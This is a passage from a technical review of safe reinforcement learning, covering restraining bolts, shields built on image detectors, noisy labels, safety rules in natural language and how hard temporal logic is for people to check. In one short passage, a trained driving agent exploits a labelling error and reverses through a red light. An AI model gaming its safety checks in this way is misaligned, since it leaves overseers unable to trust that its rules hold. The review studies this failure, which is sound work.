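
*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) describes a component that trains an agent to follow a rule whose terms the agent does not observe. The component is named after a device in *Star Wars* that limits what a droid can do. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It observes its own position and the locations of people and items. It must serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. Checking this rule requires each guest's identity and age and a record of what they have received, and the robot has none of this information.

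The bolt has sensors of its own. Its rule is a formula in LTL_f, a version of linear temporal logic for runs that end. The end of the run gives "eventually" a deadline, so a bolt can impose duties, such as "eventually serve a snack", as well as prohibitions. Part of the party rule might read

G(alcohol → ¬minor) ∧ F snack₁ ∧ F snack₂

where ¬ means "not", "alcohol" and "minor" describe the current delivery, and snack₁ means that the first guest receives a snack. If the party ends before the second guest has a snack, the robot has broken the rule.

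As with the tank, software translates the formula into an automaton that tracks the run. For two guests, the automaton can record who has received what with 4 × 4 = 16 states, plus one more to mark a violation.

The bolt never blocks an action, so it is not a shield. It changes what the agent learns by adding to the agent's reward:

R(q, s, a, q′, s′) = R_agent(s, a, s′) + Σ rᵢ

Here q is the automaton's state, s is the agent's observation, and the sum covers every rule that the run so far satisfies. To choose the size of each bonus rᵢ, the designer needs only a rough idea of how large the agent's ordinary rewards are.

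The agent also receives q as an extra observation. When the robot has just picked up a snack, where it should go depends on which guest already has one, but its own observations do not show this. With q, it can learn a different action for each stage of the task. It does not need the guests' ages, because it can learn by trial and error that taking wine to a certain seat forfeits the bonus.

Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, provide some evidence that observing the automaton's state helps. They trained simulated robots on 12 tasks with a penalty for touching hazards, and let some of the robots observe the state. At the end of training, those robots had fewer violations than the others in nine tasks and more in three. In one box-pushing task, their violations fell to 4% of an unconstrained agent's, compared with 50% for robots that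 didn't observe the state, though they also earned less reward.

De Giacomo and colleagues tested the bolt on the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent observed the position of the paddle and the position and direction of the ball, but nothing about the bricks. The bolt observed the bricks and required the agent to clear the columns from left to right. An agent that could also fire at the bricks learned to do this within five minutes on a wall of 4 by 6. With the same bolt, an agent that could only move the paddle learned it within an hour on a wall of 4 by 5. The researchers set the time limits long enough for the agent always to find a policy that followed the rule, so the results show that an agent can learn such a rule, but give little evidence of how reliably it does so in less time.

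#### What the bolt does not guarantee

De Giacomo and colleagues state that the agent may break the rule both during and after training. The bolt can demand something the agent is unable to do. Because the bolt works through reward, the best policy will also break the rule if doing so earns more from the task than obeying earns from the bolt.

Verifying a trained policy would require a model of how the agent's actions affect the bolt's features. Somebody would have to write down how the agent's features relate to the bolt's, which the method was designed to avoid. The agent can learn without this description because the world, or a simulator of it, determines both sets of features each time the agent acts.

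Their proof that the agent can do without the rule's features also contains a step that does not hold in general. With ℓ for the features that only the bolt observes, the step is

P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, a)

It says that ℓ does not help predict what happens next, because q′ follows from q and ℓ′. The reason given is correct, but ℓ′ itself can depend on ℓ.

A variation on the party example, which is not from the paper, shows how this can matter. Suppose an adult and a minor choose their seats at random before each party. The robot observes the same scene either way, and before the first delivery the automaton's state gives no information about who sits where. The robot can learn to serve only soft drinks, which is safe, but it cannot learn to offer wine to the adult alone. In the paper's experiment, people sat in fixed, known positions, so a seat identified a person.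 The agent's observations therefore have to contain enough information to follow the rule well, though nobody has to specify how they encode it. This condition need not hold exactly, since the Breakout agents learned their rule without observing which bricks remained, even though the ball's path depends on them.

### Checking positions extracted from an image

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) applies safety rules about objects to an agent that learns from images. A detector extracts object positions from the same images, and a shield checks each action against those positions. The detector only has to find objects that matter for safety. The agent handles everything else in the image, including whatever earns reward.

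Training the detector requires one picture of each relevant object and one picture of the background. Software pastes the objects onto the background in random places, rotated and flipped, so their positions are known without human labelling. A neural network learns to estimate the probability that each small block of the image contains the centre of a certain type of object. A block counts as a detection if this probability is at least 0.5 and no neighbouring block has a higher one.

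The designer also supplies a model of the motion and proves, before training, that a class of controllers is safe. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that make decisions at intervals and move continuously in between. The statement to prove has the form

init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe

In words, if the starting conditions "init" hold, then "safe" remains true no matter how many times the system takes an action allowed by "ctrl" and then moves according to the equations in "plant". KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, checks the proof. Software then derives a controller monitor, a function that determines from the object positions whether a proposed action is allowed.

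Hunt and colleagues illustrate this with an object that moves in a straight line and must not hit an obstacle. Let d be the measured distance to the obstacle, v the speed, T the time between decisions, B the braking deceleration and ε an allowance for perception error. Their condition for an acceleration a can be rearranged as

d − ε > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B)

The first two terms on the right are the distance covered before the next decision, and the last is the braking distance after it. The monitor therefore checks far enough ahead to leave room for braking, which the hand-written list for lane keeping did not.

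If the monitor rejects an action, the software picks one of the allowed actions at random. In this report's terms, this is a post-posed shield with a random backup policy. Hunt and colleagues prove that if a learning algorithm would find the best policy without the shield, it will find the best safe policy with the shield.

They tested the system in four simple two-dimensional environments, against the same learning algorithm (PPO) without a shield.

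| Environment | Unsafe actions during training, without shield | With shield | Final reward, without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the X symbols, avoid the O symbols | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Follow another car at a set distance | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clean up messes among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

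The figures are medians of at least four runs. The cleaning task rewards unsafe behaviour, because hitting an obstacle removes it and leaves new messes that the agent can clean up for more reward. The shield prevented this behaviour without lowering the final reward.

These results are an advance on shields that read positions from a simulator's memory. But detection was easy because the objects always had the same size and looked just like the pictures used to train the detector, and Hunt and colleagues describe the environments as visually simple. Zero violations show that the method works when the detector is nearly always right, but they are little evidence that it would work on a street, where the same pedestrian can look different from one minute to the next.

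### What the proof assumes about the detector

The safety proof depends on four assumptions. The starting state must be safe, with a safe action available in every state that safe actions can lead to. The model of the motion and the model of the controller must each allow for everything that can happen. The detector must place every relevant object within ε of its true position.

Given these assumptions, the theorem implies that the *extracted* positions always satisfy the rule. The true positions satisfy it only if the rule includes a large enough allowance for ε, as in the straight-line example.

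If a robot must stay at least 2 metres from people and its detector's error is at most 0.5 metres, a measured distance of 2.2 metres could be a true distance of 1.7. The shield therefore has to keep the measured distance at 2.5 metres or more. The robot will sometimes be more cautious than necessary, since a person who appears to be 2.5 metres away may really be 3 metres away. If the robot also has to locate itself in the image, with the same possible error, the two errors can add up, and the minimum measured distance rises to 3 metres.

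For a moving vehicle, the margin is added to the stopping distance. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 11 metres to stop if it coasts until the next decision, and about 11.4 if it first accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. Adding the 2-metre rule and the half-metre allowance, the measured distance must be at least 13.5 metres for the car to coast and 13.9 for it to accelerate. At a measured distance of 13.7 metres, the monitor therefore allows the car to coast but not to accelerate. Without the allowance, it would permit both. If the true distance were 13.2 metres, a car that accelerated would then stop 1.8 metres from the person and break the rule.

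Increasing the margin does not help when the detector misses an object, because the monitor checks its condition only for objects on the detector's list. A pedestrian with a score of 0.49 is not on the list, so raising the margin from 2.5 to 50 metres would make no difference. The same is true of a kind of object that the designer never thought to include, such as a fallen tree. False detections are less dangerous, but they can also make the method fail, because phantom obstacles on all sides would leave the agent with no allowed action.

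Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems". That is plausible for a robot's motion, which engineers can measure and bound, but much less so for a neural network that has to be right about every image. Tests can estimate how often its error exceeds half a metre, but they cannot show that it never does. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that absolute safety with untrusted perception is a difficult notion, and they propose testing their detectors with tools from research on adversarial attacks.

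Someone in dark clothes at night is hard to see in every frame, so a detector that misses them once is more likely to miss them again. If misses were independent, a detector that misses a person in one frame out of a thousand would miss the same person three times in a row only once in a billion attempts, and a system might tolerate occasional misses.

Some rules need no detector because they concern only the agent's own actions. Quint and colleagues also tested a rule against jittering, which forbids sequences such as left, right, left, right. To apply it, the labelling function only has to read the agent's commands. Their software tries out each proposed action on the automaton and moves to the agent's next choice if that action would break the rule. This can guarantee that the agent follows the rule as long as some action always avoids a violation, as was the case for all the rules they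 tested.

### Probabilities in place of yes and no

Detectors usually output a probability, which a threshold of 0.5 then throws away. Using it correctly requires some care. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of an office with 108 floor cells, two of which have a coffee machine. A sensor detects a machine in 99% of the cells that have one and stays silent in 99% of those that do not. When the sensor fires, the probability that a coffee machine is really there is

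(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

About a third of the detections are false alarms, because many more cells have no machine than have one. The effect is stronger for rarer objects. If a pedestrian appears in one frame out of a thousand, only 9% of the same sensor's detections would be correct. A shield that brakes at every detection would then usually brake when no pedestrian is there, and raising the detection threshold to prevent this would make the sensor miss more pedestrians.

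Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, pass the probabilities on to the rule. In their driving example, a network gives an obstacle ahead a probability of 0.8, and a hand-written rule says that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The shield adjusts how likely the agent is to take each action:

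π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

The denominator is the average safety of the agent's original policy π, so actions that are safer than average become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the agent has only two actions, accelerating and braking, and chooses each with equal probability. Accelerating is safe with probability 0.28, and braking is always safe. The average safety is 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.64, so the shield lowers the probability of accelerating from 50% to about 22%, and the risk of a crash at this step from 36% to about 16%. Yang and colleagues prove that the shield never makes a policy less safe according to the model, but 16% is still a very high risk. A shield of this type rules out an action only if its probability of being safe is zero.

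Yang and colleagues also train the agent to avoid risky choices, gradually, by adding a penalty of −log P(safe) for the adjusted policy. Every step of the calculation is differentiable, so training can adjust the agent's network through the shield. They report that their agents became safer and earned more reward than agents with other kinds of shield. But their proof of convergence to the best policy assumes perfect safety information, although they designed the method for cases where that information is imperfect.

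The probabilities also have to be realistic. If the network assigns a probability of 0.05 to an obstacle that is really there, accelerating appears to be 95.5% safe, and the shield hardly intervenes. Using probabilities instead of a threshold helps when a detection is uncertain, but not when the network makes a mistake with high confidence.

### Errors that repeat

A rule about a sequence of events needs many labels in a row, and treating their errors as independent can go badly wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, study this with reward machines, automata that pay out reward as a run progresses, much like the bolt's. In one of their examples, a robot has to dig up gold and deliver it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. Suppose it digs at a spot where it believes there is gold with probability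 0.3. If the software treats every dig as new evidence, the belief that the robot has found gold after k digs is

1 − 0.7ᵏ

This gives 0.51 after two digs and 0.83 after five. The spot either contains gold or it does not, so the belief should stay at 0.3 however often the robot digs.

Li and colleagues compared three ways of estimating the automaton's state when the labels are uncertain, then looked at how the trained agents behaved.

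| Estimate of the automaton's state | Behaviour it led to |
|---|---|
| Treat the most likely label as certain | Dug at a pyrite spot with an estimated 60% chance of gold and went straight to the depot; drove through a red light in reverse |
| Update a probability at each step, as if errors were independent | Dug repeatedly at the same spot; waited outside a kitchen while the estimate that all chores were done kept rising |
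| Predict the state from the whole history with a trained network | Dug at several different spots |

The red-light example is the clearest warning about safety. The car had only a forward-facing camera, so it could not see the light when it reversed into the crossing. The first method could not represent this uncertainty and estimated that no violation had occurred. The agent learned to exploit this error because driving through in reverse was faster. The Road Runner agent had exploited its Blocker's mistakes in the same way. One remedy would be to count a light as red unless the camera shows otherwise, though the car would sometimes wait needlessly.

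*Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) uses uncertain labels in an automaton that penalises violations. At every step, the method samples a label from the probabilities that the agent assigns to what it observes. In a grid world modelled on Minecraft, touching lava is a violation at first, but a later version of the rule allows it once the agent has collected wood and visited a workbench. Omi and colleagues report close to the minimum number of violations, but their method requires knowing in advance that the unsafe elements are detectable.

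Random labels are a particular problem for safety rules, because an automaton that has registered a violation cannot leave the violation state. If each step of a harmless run has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 63% of runs with 100 steps contain at least one, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. The agent then receives penalties unrelated to its behaviour. Ignoring isolated detections would reduce these false alarms but delay the response to a real violation.

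### Learning without true labels

In all four environments, the third method in Li and colleagues' comparison performed almost as well as an agent with access to the true labels. The method needs true labels before the agent is in use, but not afterwards. In the three larger environments, Li and colleagues trained the network on 2,000 episodes, each with the true labels and the true state of the automaton, and the agent received the true reward throughout its training.

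This is realistic where a simulator can supply the correct labels or people can label recordings afterwards. But the network is specific to one rule, so a new rule requires new training. Li and colleagues also warn that some changes in the automaton's state may be too rare for the network to learn, and for a safety rule, the violation is often one of these rare changes.

Parac and colleagues go further and learn the automaton from noisy labels alone. Their software turns each uncertain record of a run into several definite versions. If coffee has a probability of 0.65 at some step, it appears at that step in about two thirds of the versions. An inductive logic programming system then searches for a simple automaton that explains these examples. Each unexplained example only adds a penalty, so the system can leave out a few that probably result from sensor errors. The software learns a new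 automaton when the current one predicts the outcomes of runs too poorly.

In tests in a grid-based office and a continuous environment with moving coloured balls, the method did about as well as methods with a hand-written automaton, and better than a recurrent neural network that had to remember past events without an automaton.

The method still needs accurate information about how often each sensor is wrong, and certainty about whether a run has ended and whether it succeeded. Parac and colleagues consider the second requirement reasonable if, for example, a person supervises the task. One judgement per run replaces a label for every event, which means much less labelling. But to learn what counts as an unrecoverable failure, the software needs examples of failed runs, so learning a rule against accidents would require accidents, simulated or real. The method's basic belief update also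 has the same form as the one that went wrong in the gold mine. It suits a sensor whose errors are independent from step to step, but not one that keeps making the same mistake about the same object.

### Whether people and agents need a shared vocabulary

*Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm for Explainable and Advisable AI Systems* (Kambhampati et al., 2022) argues that AI systems need an interface made of symbols that people understand. People want to give advice in these symbols and expect explanations in them too. The argument leaves open whether a system must also use symbols in its own reasoning.

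The restraining bolt appears to show that an agent can follow advice without sharing the vocabulary it is written in. The Breakout agent obeyed a rule about bricks without observing any. But it could not have explained its behaviour in terms of bricks, and nobody could have proved its obedience without connecting its features to those used in the rule. A shared vocabulary thus matters more for checking and explaining behaviour than for training it.

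The vocabulary can be small. In Hunt and colleagues' game of X and O symbols, the monitor used only the positions of the agent and the O symbols. It had no term for the X symbols, which the agent learned from the image to collect. The effort grows with the number of safety rules, since every new term needs a labelling function. A rule about giving way to ambulances needs a way to recognise them, and a rule about letting children cross needs an estimate of age.

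General-purpose models may make it easier to add new terms to a rule. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a vision and language model from 2024, images of the traffic-light environment and plain-language descriptions of the rule's terms. Without training for the task, it labelled the images nearly as effectively as the network they had trained on true labels. However, the test used a simple grid world and fixed recordings of an agent that acted at random, whereas an agent in training might learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

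## Safety rules stated in ordinary language

A person who wants an agent to keep away from water can say so. Most of the methods described so far would also require that person to write a formula, a list of bad actions or a program that recognises water. Software that turned ordinary sentences into rules would save this work, but it could misread a sentence without the person noticing.

### A benchmark of written warnings

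*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced HazardWorld, a benchmark that tests whether agents can learn to obey safety rules written in ordinary language. In its grid version, the agent moves around a map of 13 by 13 cells and sees only the 7 by 7 area around it. It earns 1 point for collecting a ball, 2 for a box and 3 for a key. The map also contains lava, water and grass, and in each episode the agent is given one sentence describing what to avoid.

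| Kind of rule | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Budgetary | How often the agent may enter certain cells | Special shoes allow up to five steps on lava |
| Relational | How close the agent may come | "Water will hurt you if you are two steps or less from them." |
| Sequential | What the agent may do after an earlier event | "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass." |

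Yang and colleagues chose the rules, then paid crowd workers to put them into words. They collected 984 sentences for the grid and 2,381 for a second version, in which a simulated robot drives among fixed and moving obstacles.

### What one sentence leaves to be inferred

To obey "do not touch lava more than twice", the agent must identify the lava cells, determine the limit, and count how often it has already touched lava. Yang and colleagues use a neural network called the constraint interpreter for the first two tasks. It uses the sentence and the visible cells to predict a mask, a 7 by 7 grid with a 1 in every cell that contains lava and a 0 elsewhere. It also predicts the limit ĥ, which should be 2, from the sentence alone.

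The mask also supplies the memory. Whenever the agent stands on a marked cell, the software adds a predicted cost Ĉ of 1, and it keeps the running value

b = Σ Ĉ − ĥ

The value b starts at −2, rises to −1 after the agent first touches lava and reaches 0 after the second touch. A separate policy network receives b together with the mask, so it can learn to cross lava when b is −2 and walk around it when b is 0. A sequential rule needs a different kind of memory because the mask itself has to change. For the rule "no water after grass", the mask should stay empty until the agent has walked on grass, and mark the water from then on.

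The sentence doesn't specify whether staying on the lava for a second step counts as another touch, or whether the count ever resets. HazardWorld's designers decided both points in the program that computes the true cost. Someone would have to make similar decisions for a household robot, and its owner might not realise that there was anything to decide.

Training also changes the rule's meaning, because the task is a constrained MDP, which limits only the expected cost:

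E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ, x) ] ≤ h(x)

where C is the cost under the sentence x and h(x) is the limit. Ignoring the discount factor γ, an agent that touches lava four times in half of its runs and never in the others has an average of 2 and meets the condition, although half of its runs break the rule as most people would understand it. Yang and colleagues measure violations by the same average and leave stricter requirements to future work.

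### New wordings and new tasks

Yang and colleagues first train the interpreter on data from an agent that moves randomly through the simulator, using the correct mask and limit for each sentence. They then train the policy network on the interpreter's predicted costs, without giving it the true ones. They train the two separately because a policy trained alongside an unfinished interpreter would learn from the interpreter's mistakes.

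For the grid, they trained on 787 sentences and 10,000 maps, then evaluated on the other 197 sentences and 5,000 new maps. They also changed the task by making the key worth −3 points instead of 3. The agent could adapt to the new rewards by continuing to learn, but it received no true costs.

Compared with existing approaches, the agent earned up to 11 times as much reward and had up to 1.8 times fewer violations, but Yang and colleagues say the absolute scores still leave a lot of room for improvement. The main comparison agent, which processed the sentence and the observation in a single network, violated more constraints on the new tasks and in most cases failed to improve its reward. The separate interpreter also made it possible to impose several sentences at once by adding their masks together, without retraining the policy.

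This is good evidence for separating reading a rule from learning a task, but weaker evidence that an agent can follow whatever a user says. The test sentences were new, but they expressed rules from the same set used in training. An interpreter that has learned "avoid the lava" may handle "steer clear of the lava" and still fail on a rule about something absent from its training. Somebody also had to program the true cost function for every rule before the interpreter could learn to read it. The researchers had removed invalid sentences beforehand, which nobody would do for a real user.

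*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) tries to remove some of these limits. It replaces the interpreter's text network with language models already trained on large amounts of text, and uses them to predict costs when no true cost function is available. In the experiments, agents had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. But if predicted costs are the only costs an agent receives, training does not discourage violations that the language model fails to recognise.

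### From sentences to formulas

A language model can also translate the sentence into a temporal-logic formula. Existing software can then build a shield from it, and a person can at least try to read the result. In LTL, the lava rule becomes

¬F(lava ∧ XF(lava ∧ XF lava))

In words, the agent never touches lava at one step, again at a later step, and a third time after that. Suppose the translator leaves out both X's:

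¬F(lava ∧ F(lava ∧ F lava))

"Eventually" includes the present step, so a single touch now counts as all three. This formula forbids the agent from touching lava at all.

The example also shows why translation accuracy is hard to measure. A score based on matching symbols would rate the second formula as nearly correct. It would also penalize translating "always x" as ¬F¬x instead of Gx, although the two formulas mean the same thing. A better test is whether the same runs satisfy both formulas, which software can check. Either test needs a correct formula for comparison, which a user who needs the translation does not have.

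Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* that earlier work improved the quality of translations into temporal logic without checking them against safety constraints. Their system adds this check, and they report violation rates of 0% on several benchmarks. Those rates seem to describe the formulas rather than the behaviour of an agent that follows them. A formula can also satisfy every safety constraint it is checked against and still misstate what the user asked for.

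Some researchers try to quantify the risk of a wrong translation. In *NL2RCtrl*, Bayat and Jungers (2026) aim to build controllers from natural-language requirements while controlling this kind of risk. They cite ConformalNL2LTL, which translates instructions into LTL with a statistical guarantee of correctness. It uses conformal prediction, a technique that sets its margins using examples with known answers. Such guarantees assume that new cases resemble those examples, so they may not hold for a user who phrases rules unusually.

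Language models have particular trouble translating ordinary-language rules into logic. *LogicSkills* (2026) tested several models on formal reasoning and found that they were good at judging whether an argument is valid, but much worse at turning sentences into logic. They were also weak at constructing counterexamples, which are needed to show that a proposed rule permits something bad. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) notes that language models make mistakes when translating requirements and need accurate human supervision. It presents an automatic check for whether a set of requirements is consistent, which would expose two rules that contradict each other but not a rule that is consistent and wrong.

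### Whether the behaviour matches the sentence

Testing an agent's behaviour can expose problems that a comparison of formulas would miss. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which a robot pushes a bowl and should preferably not touch the table while doing so. The rule uses signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for measured quantities such as height or speed. With z for the measured height, it can be written as

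G(contact → z > 0.25)

STL also gives each run a score for the margin by which it satisfies the rule. When the researchers scored six trained policies, the runs fell into two groups, with scores around 80 and around 0. The high scores came from runs in which the robot never touched the bowl. The formula is a reasonable translation of the preference, but a robot that does nothing satisfies it perfectly, so the score is only useful alongside a measure of whether the robot completed its task.

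Even a formula that covers the whole task may not be enough. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) used STL scores to guide training so that robots could also learn from failed attempts. One task with timed steps also worked on a real robot. In table tennis, the real robot reached the ball and sometimes hit it validly, but did not send it to the target. The researchers attribute this partly to inaccurate models of contact. *LogicGuard* (2025) uses temporal-logic rules to improve plans written by language models. It tested them only in two simulated environments, and its authors call it a first step.

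### Whether people can check the formula

If translation needs human supervision, someone has to understand the formula. Researchers often assume that people can. For example, Yu, Ye and Zhuo (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, say that writing policies as explicit symbolic expressions can make them easier for people to understand. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers that made similar claims about temporal logic, none of which had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's authors.

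They then ran such a test with 62 people, most of whom had no training in formal methods. Each person saw 30 pairs of a map and an STL rule for a capture-the-flag game, in which the blue team had to avoid red players and bring back a flag. For each pair, they decided whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could obey it.

Participants answered correctly 45% of the time on average (standard deviation 20 percentage points). Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%, but because half of the rules were valid, a person who approved every rule would have scored about 50%.

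The errors also went in the dangerous direction. People judged valid rules correctly more often than not, but they misjudged rules that allowed a loss more than half the time. Checking a rule's safety means looking for a plan that loses, but Siu and colleagues suggest that participants stopped once they found one that wins.

Participants saw some rules as formulas, some translated into indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues do not apply the 45% figure directly to real robots because the game was artificial, the task was new to everyone and little was at stake.

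In a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tried to make people look for failures. They asked 55 people to judge ten rules each as "valid" or "invalid". Two of the three groups had to draw three winning example runs before answering "valid", or one losing run before answering "invalid". In one of these groups, software also checked that the runs obeyed the rule. Overall accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between the groups. This is higher than in the earlier study, but it isn't clear progress, because guessing between two answers already gives 50%. Three winning runs also can't prove that a rule is valid, so people may have kept looking for successes despite the exercise.

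Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) report in *Little Tricky Logic* that writing formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) is harder than reading them. They asked students and researchers with some knowledge of LTL to translate short statements from English into LTL and from LTL into English.

| Participants | Wrong when translating English into LTL | Wrong when translating LTL into English |
|---|---|---|
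| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out a G. In the water tank's rule, omitting the G at the front of the third line would be serious, because the requirement to keep a closed valve closed would then apply only at the start of a run. Greenman and colleagues chose questions that earlier students had often got wrong, so error rates for typical formulas may be lower.

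When a language model writes the formula, the person is left with the easier of these two tasks. But the user needs to know what the formula says and, more importantly, whether obeying it is enough to prevent harm. Siu and colleagues tested the second question, and the results were much worse.

Siu and colleagues suggest asking people to choose between several rules, or showing them example runs alongside the rule. Users could also judge only the behaviour. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to evaluate robot policies, says human verdicts are the labels closest to the intended task but are expensive to obtain. The expense grows when accidents are rare, as it does for the Blocker's labels.

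### From system requirements to a learned component

Engineers who build safety-critical machines usually start with the hazards of the whole system and work down to its parts, collecting evidence at each stage. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt one such procedure to reinforcement learning. Their version, AMLAS-RL, has six stages. Engineers set safety requirements for the system, turn them into requirements on the learned component, plan the training and tests, train the agent, verify it and deploy it. If a requirement does not hold, they return to an earlier stage.

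The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal among eight unsafe zones and an obstacle. Its energy lasts for 250 steps. A hazard analysis found that a total of about 20 steps in unsafe zones could put the goods at substantial risk. This led to three requirements:

- SR1: the vehicle reaches its destination before its energy runs out, with a probability of at least 0.6.
- SR2: the vehicle spends no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones.
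- SR3: the probability of hitting the obstacle is at most 0.1.

Imrie and colleagues decided that these rules needed no further translation, because the learned component controls the whole vehicle. The agent, however, learns from a reward that gives it points for moving closer to the goal and is meant to deduct 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. This reward does not include the limit of 20 steps, and it deducts the same amount for the 21st step as for the first. Only the tests can therefore show whether the trained vehicle respects the limit.

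| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development team, 1,000 missions | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification team, 500 missions | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification team, 250 missions starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Calculation with a model built from 5,000 missions | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The verification team works independently, and the developers do not see its plan. This arrangement was useful here because the vehicle met the requirements in general tests but failed SR1 and SR2 when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the engineers should revise their plans for training and testing.

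The general tests are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. SR2 limits the steps spent in unsafe zones on every mission, but the tests compare only the average with the limit. If a quarter of the missions spent 47 steps in unsafe zones and the rest spent 5, the average would be 15.5, but a quarter of the missions would break the rule. For SR1, the result of 60.2% from 1,000 missions has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the true rate could be below 60%. The 57.6% result has a margin of about 6 points, so it doesn't establish a failure either.

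Two formulas in the paper also appear to contain mistakes. The reward formula subtracts a penalty that is already negative, so as printed the vehicle gains 10 points for a collision. In the verification formulas, the codes for "collided" and "reached the goal" seem to be swapped, so as printed the vehicle must crash in at least 60% of missions and reach the goal in at most 10%. As with the CartPole rule, the mistakes are most likely only in the printed formulas, since the descriptions in words and the test results make sense.

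### Rules about causes and intentions

Some rules cannot be translated into a list of forbidden actions. In *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, Ashton (2021) sorts laws by what one has to know to decide whether an agent has broken them.

| Type of law | Example | What a decision may require |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | Driving above 30 miles per hour in a town | The current state |
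| Forbidden state that the agent caused | A trading program causing a disorderly market | What caused the state |
| Forbidden conduct | Careless driving | Past actions |
| Conduct with a forbidden result | Causing death by careless driving | Past actions and states, and what caused the result |
| Attempt or preparation | Attempted murder | Likely consequences, even if they never happened |
| Intent | Placing market orders in order to cancel them | The agent's purpose |

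Past actions are the easiest of these to handle, because a designer can add a variable that records them, as the tank's shield did for the valve. Ashton warns that this may become inefficient when there are many laws about conduct, because each one enlarges the state space.

An ordinary safety rule treats a drone over a forbidden area the same way whether it flew there or the wind blew it there, but a law may forbid only the first. To tell the two cases apart, the software also needs a causal model that can estimate what would have happened if the drone had acted differently.

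Intent is harder still to check. Suppose two trading programs place the same order in the same market and cancel it a second later. One cancels because the price has changed. The other never meant to trade and placed the order to mislead other traders, a practice known as spoofing. A shield that checks the current state and action against a list has to treat both programs alike, even if it also remembers past actions. Forbidding every cancellation would stop the honest program too.

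Under Ashton's earlier definition, an agent directly intends a state if its action foreseeably causes that state and the agent desires it. The values a reinforcement-learning agent has learned for different states could give some indication of what it "desires". But a model-free agent does not explicitly predict what will follow its action, so it is unclear what foreseeing would mean for it. The law sometimes uses an objective test instead, based on what was foreseeable from the outside. Under that test, a conveniently inaccurate model of the world would not excuse an agent's illegal policy.

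Ashton's paper sets out what such an agent would need and contains no experiments. He cautions that he writes as a computer scientist, not a lawyer, and says any definition of intent would have to be one a court would accept. In 2021 he knew of no temporal logic that could express intention, although other researchers had already written the rules for road junctions in a variant of linear temporal logic (LTL).

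A designer could replace the rule about intent with a measurable one, such as a limit on the share of orders that a program may cancel. A shield could enforce this limit, but it would sometimes block an honest trader in a fast-moving market, and it would miss a program that misled other traders with only a few orders.

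## Whether an agent learns safety behind a filter

A shield controls which actions reach the environment, but not which actions the agent learns to propose. A car that never left the road in training may still have a policy that would steer it off the road without the shield. What the agent learns about safety depends largely on what the training algorithm records when the shield changes an action. Much of the research on this question comes from control engineering, where people usually call a shield a safety filter.

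### What to record when the filter changes an action

Suppose a car is close to the left edge of the road, where it can safely steer left by at most 0.2. The agent proposes 0.9, the filter executes 0.2 instead, and the car earns a reward of 5. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list four ways to record this step for training:

| Method | What the agent records, if the penalty is 1 |
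|---|---|
| Credit the proposal | 0.9 earned 5 |
| Penalise the proposal | 0.9 earned 4 |
| Credit only the executed action | 0.2 earned 5 |
| Penalise the proposal and credit the executed action | 0.9 earned 4, and 0.2 earned 5 |

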